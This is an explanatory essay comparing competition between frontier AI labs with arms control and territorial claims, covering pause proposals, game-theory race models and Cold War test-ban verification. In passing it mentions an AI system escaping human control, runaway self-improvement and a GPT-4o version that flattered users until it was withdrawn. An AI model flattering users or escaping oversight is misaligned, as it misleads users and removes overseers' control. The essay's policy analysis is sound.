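# Arms Control and Territorial Claims as Analogies for Competition Between Private AI Labs

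## Why are AI companies compared with rival states?

Writers on AI policy often compare competition between leading AI companies to rivalry between states. They sometimes draw on arms control, the agreements through which hostile governments have limited their weapons, to consider whether competing companies could agree to slow down. A looser version of the comparison, seldom spelled out, treats a lead in AI as territory that a company can take and hold.

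The companies are the frontier labs ("labs" from here on), which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, still widely called xAI. They sell much the same product, access to a general-purpose AI model, and need enormous sums to train the next one. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI were each trying to dominate the market before a share listing that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

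Being ahead may also matter because the labs use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model helps build the next one. This repeating use of AI systems to build more capable ones is called recursive self-improvement, and it has no close parallel in most markets. If the process ran with little human help, a small lead might grow into a very large one.

AI companies are compared with rival states partly because their leaders say they want to slow down, but no company is willing to do so alone. Other companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, compete hard without prompting calls for arms control. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all say they support slowing down, though they differ on how. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum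 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Governments have often seen their weapons programmes in the same way. The labs' work also affects security directly. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the labs as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules for them.

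### The vocabulary, with a case for each term

Arms control means agreed or reciprocal limits on how rivals build, test, deploy or use weapons. New START, for example, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

Verification means judging, from any source of evidence, whether a party keeps its commitments. For a ban on nuclear tests, much of that evidence is seismic. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Inspection is the part of verification that relies on people with access to a site, its records or its staff. In early 1963, seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site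 inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

A restraint commitment is a promise not to do something one could do. A party may make it alone, on condition that others do the same, or by agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rests on an exchange of such promises. As McNamara (2024) summarises it in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, the recognised nuclear powers would eventually disarm, and the other signatories would not acquire nuclear weapons. Defection means breaking a commitment, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Detecting defection does not ensure that anyone will stop it. When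 Germany rearmed in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the other parties knew but lacked the will to enforce the terms, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

The second comparison is with territorial claims, which are assertions of exclusive authority over a bounded area that others may recognise or dispute. Argentina, Britain and Chile, for instance, claim overlapping parts of Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left those claims in place without settling them.

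### Anthropic's essay and the first replies

McNamara was already weighing nuclear analogies for AI in January 2024, but the 2026 debate took shape when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. Much of the essay presents evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the essay acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *When AI builds itself* concludes that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It says Anthropic expects it would use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a soft form of conditional restraint commitment,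 because the company predicts what it would do but does not bind itself to do it.

A pause would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark themselves call this an "arms control problem", and they think it is harder than earlier ones even if the aim is only detection (roughly, noticing signs of a breach), which is a lower standard than verification (confirming that there is no breach). A training run, the long computation that produces a model, is easier to conceal than a missile silo, and its inputs have many other uses. The reward for cheating is also large, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

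They do offer one encouraging precedent, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of ground-launched missiles and let inspectors confirm it. But such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark do not believe the labs have that long. A single lab could pause immediately, but in their view that would change which company is ahead and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

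In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine, and gave a slowdown "zero chance". The magazine's reporter noted that the essay appeared days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can have selfish reasons for listing the conditions of a pause and still list them correctly.

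Gordon Goldstein took the proposal more seriously. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no institutional position, Goldstein (2026) calls the proposal AI arms control and lists five obstacles. He argues that there is too little time and that past arms control is an inadequate model. Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part. China, home to labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed, is also unlikely to cooperate.

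Goldstein credits Anthropic with acknowledging every obstacle except the fifth. That is generous in the case of chips, because the sentence he quotes, on progress depending entirely on available computing power, is about a future in which AI systems already build their successors, not about policing a pause. The argument that a pause needs control of the chip supply chain is Goldstein's own, and so is the fifth obstacle. Both are substantial additions. He observes that Favaro and Clark ask for labs "in multiple countries" but never name China. He is less reliable on the technical evidence. He reports that Claude came to run its own operating code 52 times faster, but the figure comes from a test in which Claude rewrote a small model's training code to speed it up.

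### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. The signatories warn that automated research could produce systems that no one can understand or control, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but leave open whether to use those means.

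The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted a figure of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has since written two essays on pacing, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relayed a rough count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (close to a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). He found xAI conspicuously missing. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement, while Meta declined to comment.

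The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports some of their differences, drawn from comments they attached to the statement. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government intervenes. Leo Gao of OpenAI sees a "deadly race" and compares self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people inside the labs think no lab can slow down alone, but much weaker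 evidence that they would accept any given agreement.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work outside the labs, take a similar halfway position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want to speed up work on verification technology but are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

### Is arms control the right comparison?

Daley gives the most careful defence of the comparison, but he calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." By method he means arms-control scholars' practical knowledge of what an outsider can observe, what an inspector learns by accident and how much uncertainty politicians will tolerate. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. But if a race in AI could end in a lasting monopoly, the leader has no comparable reason to hold back.

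In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir would keep arms control's red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, but he sees no way to enforce a pause, because an inspector cannot examine a model as one examines a reactor. Daley is more hopeful on this point, since a large training cluster is a physical installation that needs power and cooling. Shaw and colleagues agree that AI fits poorly into treaties designed for things that states can define, limit and monitor. They propose that labs, governments and weapons experts work out restraints together before the technology settles into forms that are hard to restrict.

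Other writers would drop the comparison. McNamara sees some value in it but reports that critics call it an irrelevant distraction from the new rules that AI needs. Dodge and Hochberg think it is dangerous. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that treating it as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a "category error" (the phrase comes from a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote). They mainly fear that China would cheat on an agreement while American law forced American companies to comply.

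Nearly all of these arguments concern governments. Daley's worked example is a deal between Washington and Beijing, Amir writes about states that fear one another, and Dodge and Hochberg's objection depends on only one party living under the rule of law. OpenAI and Anthropic don't differ in that way, because both answer to the same courts, but the difference returns once a Chinese lab matters to the outcome. An argument about states may therefore hold, fail or change its meaning when applied to companies, so each one needs to be checked.

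### Ground, rushes and frontiers

There has been no such debate about the territorial comparison, which appears mostly in vocabulary. A "frontier" model takes its name from the edge of settled country, and "land grab" is business slang for rushing to sign up customers before competitors do. "Race" fits both comparisons, since people race for land as well as for weapons. The article in Homeland Security Newswire calls the industry a "gold rush" and describes companies as afraid of "losing ground to competitors." These are figures of speech, and the article contains no argument that a lead in AI behaves like land.

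In an NPR report carried by WKAR, David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, raised the real concern that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever has the strongest model today. He puts his own institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, a freeze works like a boundary drawn when some parties already hold the best land. Bellamy does not make that comparison himself, and anyone who wants to develop it has to draw on work in the law, history and economics of territory that was not written with AI in mind.

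### A test for both comparisons

Any two rivalries are alike in some way, so resemblance alone is weak support for an analogy. A feature of arms control or of territorial claims transfers to the labs only if what made it work between states is also present between labs. *AI and Arms Control*, a paper on military uses of AI, similarly examines why some past attempts at arms control succeeded and others failed before it turns to AI.

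During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos without asking permission. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that silo-based missiles need large, fixed structures that are comparatively easy to tell apart from anything else. The early treaties limited launchers, and each silo was a launcher, so counting silos helped greatly in checking whether a party had complied.

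A lab's data centre is also large and fixed in place, so satellites could help to find it. But satellite images can't show whether the building is being used to answer customers' questions, run research that an agreement permits or train a model that it forbids. Counting buildings also doesn't give the number of training runs, which is what a pause would limit. Satellite counting therefore can't establish whether a lab has stopped, which is the most important question. It remains open whether the computing work inside could be counted instead. Each superpower also had its own satellites and analysts, whereas a lab that wanted to watch a rival from above would have to buy commercial images or depend on a government with its own reasons for looking.

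## Is the competition between labs an arms race?

Arms control rests on the claim that hostile states share interests even in military matters, which many Americans found hard to accept in the 1950s. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the claim its best-known form in 1961, writing that military relations between potential enemies contain "strong elements of mutual interest" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Neither side may want a war, and both gain if the competition becomes cheaper and less risky, or if any war that breaks out stays limited.

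Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains how two states that both prefer peace could still end up fighting. If their weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, a state that thinks war is likely has a reason to strike, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its preparations alarm the other side, which prepares in turn. If each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack, neither has to hurry. A state can therefore gain when its enemy's missiles become harder to destroy. Schelling (2005), in an essay from 1960, called this "military collaboration with potential enemies" and thought it a much larger subject than disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control* adds that such collaboration need not reduce the number of weapons.

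Jervis also gives the main objection, which is that some wars begin because an aggressive state expects to profit and nobody deters it. Such a state and its rivals have a narrower common interest in limits. So the reasoning holds only if there is an outcome that both sides want to avoid and that limits would make less likely. The superpowers both wanted to avoid nuclear war. For labs, the obvious candidate is a disaster caused by hurried development, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon.

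### Two labs and a payoff table

Suppose two labs each choose between racing and restraint. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 2. The numbers are invented for illustration. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Lab A races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

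Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if Lab B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if Lab B races. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Because each lab gains by breaking a promise to hold back, such promises do not help unless the labs expect to deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a breach.

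Now suppose that if one or both labs race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. The expected payoff then falls from 10 to 5 for a lab that races alone, and from 2 to 1 for each lab if both race. A lab that holds back while the other races still gets 0.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab now does better by showing restraint if the other does (6 against 5), but still does better by racing if the other races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both labs would keep an agreement if they trusted each other to keep it, but if they start out racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

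The more likely disaster is, the less a lab needs to trust its rival before holding back. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, Lab A should hold back if it thinks Lab B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to about 29 per cent if the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, and rises to about 69 per cent if it is 45 per cent. Below a 40 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth more than the 6 that Lab A gets when both labs hold back. The prisoner's dilemma then returns, and Lab A does better by racing even if it is certain that Lab B will hold back.

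The labs' behaviour depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. Suppose Lab A puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and Lab B puts it at 10 per cent. Lab B expects a payoff of 9 from racing alone, so it races. Lab A would have preferred a joint halt, but it knows Lab B will race, so it races too. One sceptical lab is enough to undo the agreement, which is why arguments about whether labs could agree to slow down so often become arguments about how dangerous AI is.

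Several researchers have applied versions of this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not dominate the losers. They then raise the value of mutual restraint, which produces an assurance game. They ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, but that order is disputed. Racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same in their table until the last step, so the assurance game depends on the benefits they expect from cooperation. They concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing cooperation.

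Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion starting from the assumptions of those who favour a race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

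The clearest statement of the condition comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Two equally matched countries develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving first. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Write F for the value of arriving first, S for the value of arriving second and c for the cost that accelerated development imposes on both. Accelerating pays, even against a cautious rival, when

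(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

The left side is the improvement in a country's chance of arriving first, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If first place is worth 100, second place 20 and x is 30 per cent, the left side is 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from the shared danger is less than 16. If the harm is greater, mutual caution becomes stable, though mutual haste remains stable too.

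Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, finds that a single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries. These models have very similar logic, but none of them measures the danger, so they can't be used to determine which game matches the real competition.

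They also model states. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but the public could lose far more in a disaster. An owner who counts only the company's losses will therefore use a smaller c than a government would, and will race in cases where a government would hold back. But the people who run labs would face any disaster along with everyone else, and some of them say they fear one.

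### More rivals and better information

The tables give a lab two choices, to race or to hold back, but in practice it can also decide how much caution to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, centres on that decision.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind whose project succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's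 success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters in the race compared with cutting corners, so a team can get far ahead by being reckless only when µ is small.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would win one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), with s capped at full safety. More teams (n) or more enmity (e) lower safety, and a larger µ raises it.

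Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two further cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which it knows everybody's. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in every row. Reducing enmity lowers it a great deal. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

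Surprisingly, the leader has more reason to cut safety sharply when everyone's capability is known, because it can see how close the next team is. If it leads by 0.2, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's. At maximum enmity, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will do this whenever it would still have some chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

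Both results have exceptions. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. With µ = 5 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

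Labs probably come closest to the case in which everyone's capability is known. They publish test scores, and rivals can buy access to most of their AI models. That is awkward for arms control, in which more knowledge of the other side is usually considered a benefit. But the theoretical model only covers knowledge of how far rivals have got. It contains no agreement, so it doesn't cover knowledge of whether rivals are keeping one. A lab could in principle learn that a competitor had stopped training without learning how good its unreleased AI model was, and a verification scheme for labs would be better if it kept these two kinds of knowledge separate.

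Sarah Kreps argues almost the reverse about states. Her essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals have and may assume the worst. Faster and more visible progress could then make the world more stable. The two arguments are compatible because they are about different mistakes. Kreps worries that a government will start a conflict through misjudgement, while Armstrong and colleagues worry that a developer will skip precautions because it has judged its rivals correctly. Armstrong and colleagues' worry fits labs better, since labs can't go to war with each other.

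The model has serious limits. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that nobody earns money along the way or can drop out, and that the race ends when one team finishes. As Abraham and colleagues point out, it also leaves out what drives the teams to invest in the first place. The percentages above are results of the model, not estimates of the danger from real labs. The direction of the effects still holds, and on that basis Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which will be uncomfortable for anyone who likes competitive markets.

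### Does the first lab to arrive win for good?

The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to reach AGI would keep its monopoly almost permanently and that its rival would lose its sovereignty. In this account, the United States and China race even though both know the technology is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of ruin but only the winner gets the prize. The essay calls this the "suicide region".

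In the payoff table, if racing alone is worth 10, a 40 per cent chance of disaster makes restraint as attractive as racing. If racing alone is worth 100 and everything else stays the same, the chance has to reach 94 per cent. Recursive self-improvement could make the prize so large that restraint would be the better choice only if disaster were almost certain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that first place is worth so much. They picture AI capability as a long series of levels. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it would dominate one at level 29. The winner would need a wide lead, which they argue is hard to get. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, so that advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can train their own models on the answers of the leader's models, a technique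 called distillation. Spies can steal a model, and the security of the leading companies in 2025 was too weak to stop a determined state. A government that expected to lose could sabotage its rival's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument from self-improvement. A lasting win requires the winner to stay in control of its AI, and loss of control is most likely when progress is very rapid and hurried. This is a good reason to doubt that the prize is certain, but it does not show that the prize is small. They also say that their considerations are inconclusive, and that better algorithms could produce large leads if each gain helps to find the next.

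Other writers doubt the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. In another essay in the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

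The arguments on both sides need adjusting before they apply to companies. Fearon's point about the protection nuclear weapons give does not apply between labs, and a lab that bombed a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime. Distillation and diminishing returns work between companies just as they do between countries, and employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them. The Lowy Institute essay's argument depends on defeat being nearly as bad as ruin. A lab that loses may go bankrupt or be bought, but its engineers will find other work and its investors will usually own shares in something else. Losing is therefore much less frightening for a company, which weakens the case that it must race at any risk. How firmly a leading lab holds its position depends partly on how often the lead has changed hands, a question the territorial comparison raises directly.

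Whether or not leads last, a lab acts on what it expects. If Lab A in the first table were well ahead and both labs raced, it would expect to get 8 and Lab B would expect to get 2. Mutual restraint would give each of them 6. Lab B would gain from an agreement, but Lab A would lose. Even perfect inspection would give Lab A no reason to sign, because the obstacle is its confidence that it will win.

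A shared danger can make the leader willing to sign again. If racing carries more than a 25 per cent chance of disaster, Lab A's expected payoff falls from 8 to below the 6 it would get from the agreement. The surer a lab is of a large and permanent win, the greater the danger must be before it will sign. The leader might also sign an agreement that preserved its lead, though its rivals would then have less reason to join.

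### Commercial and military motives

A government buys missiles to deter attacks, in the hope of never using them. Missiles earn nothing, and limiting them saves money, which is one of the mutual interests that Schelling and Halperin listed. An agreement between labs would instead limit a product that each lab relies on selling to pay its staff, because the source of the danger is the lab's next model.

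Abraham and colleagues include something like this in a longer version of their model. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn a return from ordinary progress while they wait. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, they collect ordinary returns for an average of nine rounds before it comes. If accelerating earns one unit more per round than the normal pace, the shared danger has to be nine units greater before caution becomes stable. For a lab, the return in each round is revenue, and releasing a better model sooner usually brings in more of it. So a lab could have strong reasons to race even if it thought being first to AGI was worth very little.

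Training a new model is a major expense for a lab. If every lab stopped at once, each could keep selling its existing models without paying for the next generation, so a joint pause might even be profitable. A lab that stopped alone would save the same money but lose customers to its rivals. Commercial motives therefore discourage a lab from pausing alone but may encourage a joint pause. The potential profit would also make an agreement to pause look suspicious to a competition regulator.

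Profit plays a part in military arms races too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes an old criticism of the military-industrial complex, that arms makers lobby politicians because they profit from preparations for war. But arms makers are suppliers, and a government can sign a treaty over their objections, whereas an AI company that profits from the competition would have to restrain itself.

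The best evidence that competition already affects the labs' caution comes from the researcher Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection. He notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. He adds that two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, whereas outside testing now took a few days to a few weeks. He thinks better testing methods explain part of the change and competition explains some of the rest, because companies still released models with faults they could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

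This shows that labs cut corners under pressure, but it doesn't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would drop its safeguards whatever its rivals did. A policy of dropping them only if rivals do fits an assurance game, although such a policy is easy to write and so is weak evidence of the payoffs a lab actually faces.

AI labs also differ from the superpowers in having customers. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces lost a service when the superpowers limited their missiles, but a pause in AI would delay tools that people want for medicine, research and ordinary office work. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 projection that AI could be worth between 17.1 and 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide. A pause would postpone those gains but not necessarily cancel them. The two-lab table counts only what the labs receive. An agreement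 that gives each lab 6 might leave the public safer but worse served, and whether it is a good agreement depends on how it affects people outside the labs.

A lab's investors and employees can also leave more easily than a state's taxpayers and soldiers can. If one lab holds back while its rivals continue, shareholders can sell and ambitious researchers can move to a company that is still building. This makes holding back alone even less attractive than it would be if the lab lost only sales. If all the leading labs hold back together, investors and researchers have fewer places to go, so the threat of departures matters less, but any lab outside the agreement gains an advantage from it. Departures can also discourage racing, since more than a thousand lab employees have asked for the means to slow down, and some of them might leave a lab that raced recklessly.

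The largest difference between AI labs and states in an arms race is that the labs do not expect to attack each other. Schelling and Halperin worried most about weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and much of arms control consists of ways to remove that reward. OpenAI may fear losing customers or its best researchers to Anthropic, but the two companies don't need a pause in training to keep them from fighting. The original argument for arms control rested mainly on a shared interest in avoiding war, which has no equivalent between labs. If labs share an interest in limits, nearly all of it has to come from the danger of the technology itself. That is a weaker basis for limits in one respect, because the labs disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone accepted that nuclear weapons kill people.

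Fear of attack returns when governments treat a lab's progress as national strength. *AI race*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely in a way that a race between private firms would not. If the American or the Chinese government came to believe that a lab in the other country was about to win the race permanently, it would have the same reason to strike first that worried Schelling and Halperin.

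## Can AI development be observed as weapons were?

Governments have mostly managed to verify limits on weapons that were large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else, such as battleships. The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the world wars, capped the great powers' biggest warships without providing for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that a rival might hide a little extra tonnage, but thought a "large excess would be readily detected."

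The same governments discussed limits on military aircraft but made no progress. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and photographs of an air force did not show how fast it could grow in wartime. The United States ruled out direct limits because nobody could tell which parts of the aircraft industry were civilian and which were military.

Better instruments later expanded what treaties could limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that improved satellites explain why talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Negotiators also considered what their instruments could detect when choosing what to limit. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried. The governments worried about nuclear warheads, but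 missiles were easier to check, so they gave up some conventional missiles as well.

Later treaties added data exchanges. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each superpower declared the number, type and location of its weapons that the treaties limited. The other side checked the list with satellites, site visits and radar that tracked test flights. A declaration makes checking much easier, because finding a single missile that isn't on the list is evidence of a breach.

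### Three inspections or seven

Satellites cannot photograph an explosion deep underground, so a full ban on nuclear tests depended on seismometers. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the experts had not settled who would staff the posts, or who would decide when a tremor needed an on-site inspection. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

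The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of a sample of the unexplained tremors. Its early figure of 20 visits a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three visits in August 1960 and withdrew the proposal in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

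At the end of 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, apparently believing that he was accepting an American offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side understood Dean to have said two to four a year, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Washington lowered its number to seven early in 1963. Its formal proposal of 1 April paired the seven inspections with seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history at the LBJ Library (2025). Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

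A simple calculation shows why negotiators haggled over the number of inspections. Suppose a cheat hides ten tests among 100 unexplained tremors, inspectors choose which tremors to visit at random, and a visit always reveals a test. Three visits have a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven have a 53 per cent chance, and twenty have a 90 per cent chance. If the cheat hides only one test, the chances fall to 3, 7 and 20 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but none of the proposed quotas came close to guaranteeing that they would catch a lone test.

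Officials in Washington were divided over how much doubt to accept. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep testing in any case. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had demanded an ironclad verification system since Eisenhower's time.

Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, shows that both sides could base their arguments on real physics. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of the ban assumed that a cheating government could dig such a cavity and contain the blast, and they considered that possibility reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen to a government that got caught. Better seismometers could reduce the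 disagreement but not settle it.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the American envoy Averell Harriman's telegram in the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. (The LBJ Library's history puts the withdrawal after the treaty was signed, but the telegram is better evidence.) The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

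The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford add that it helped the superpowers' weapons programmes by making underground tests routine. These tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have breached the treaty, but the National Security Archive (2013) found that both superpowers escaped public criticism for the leaks.

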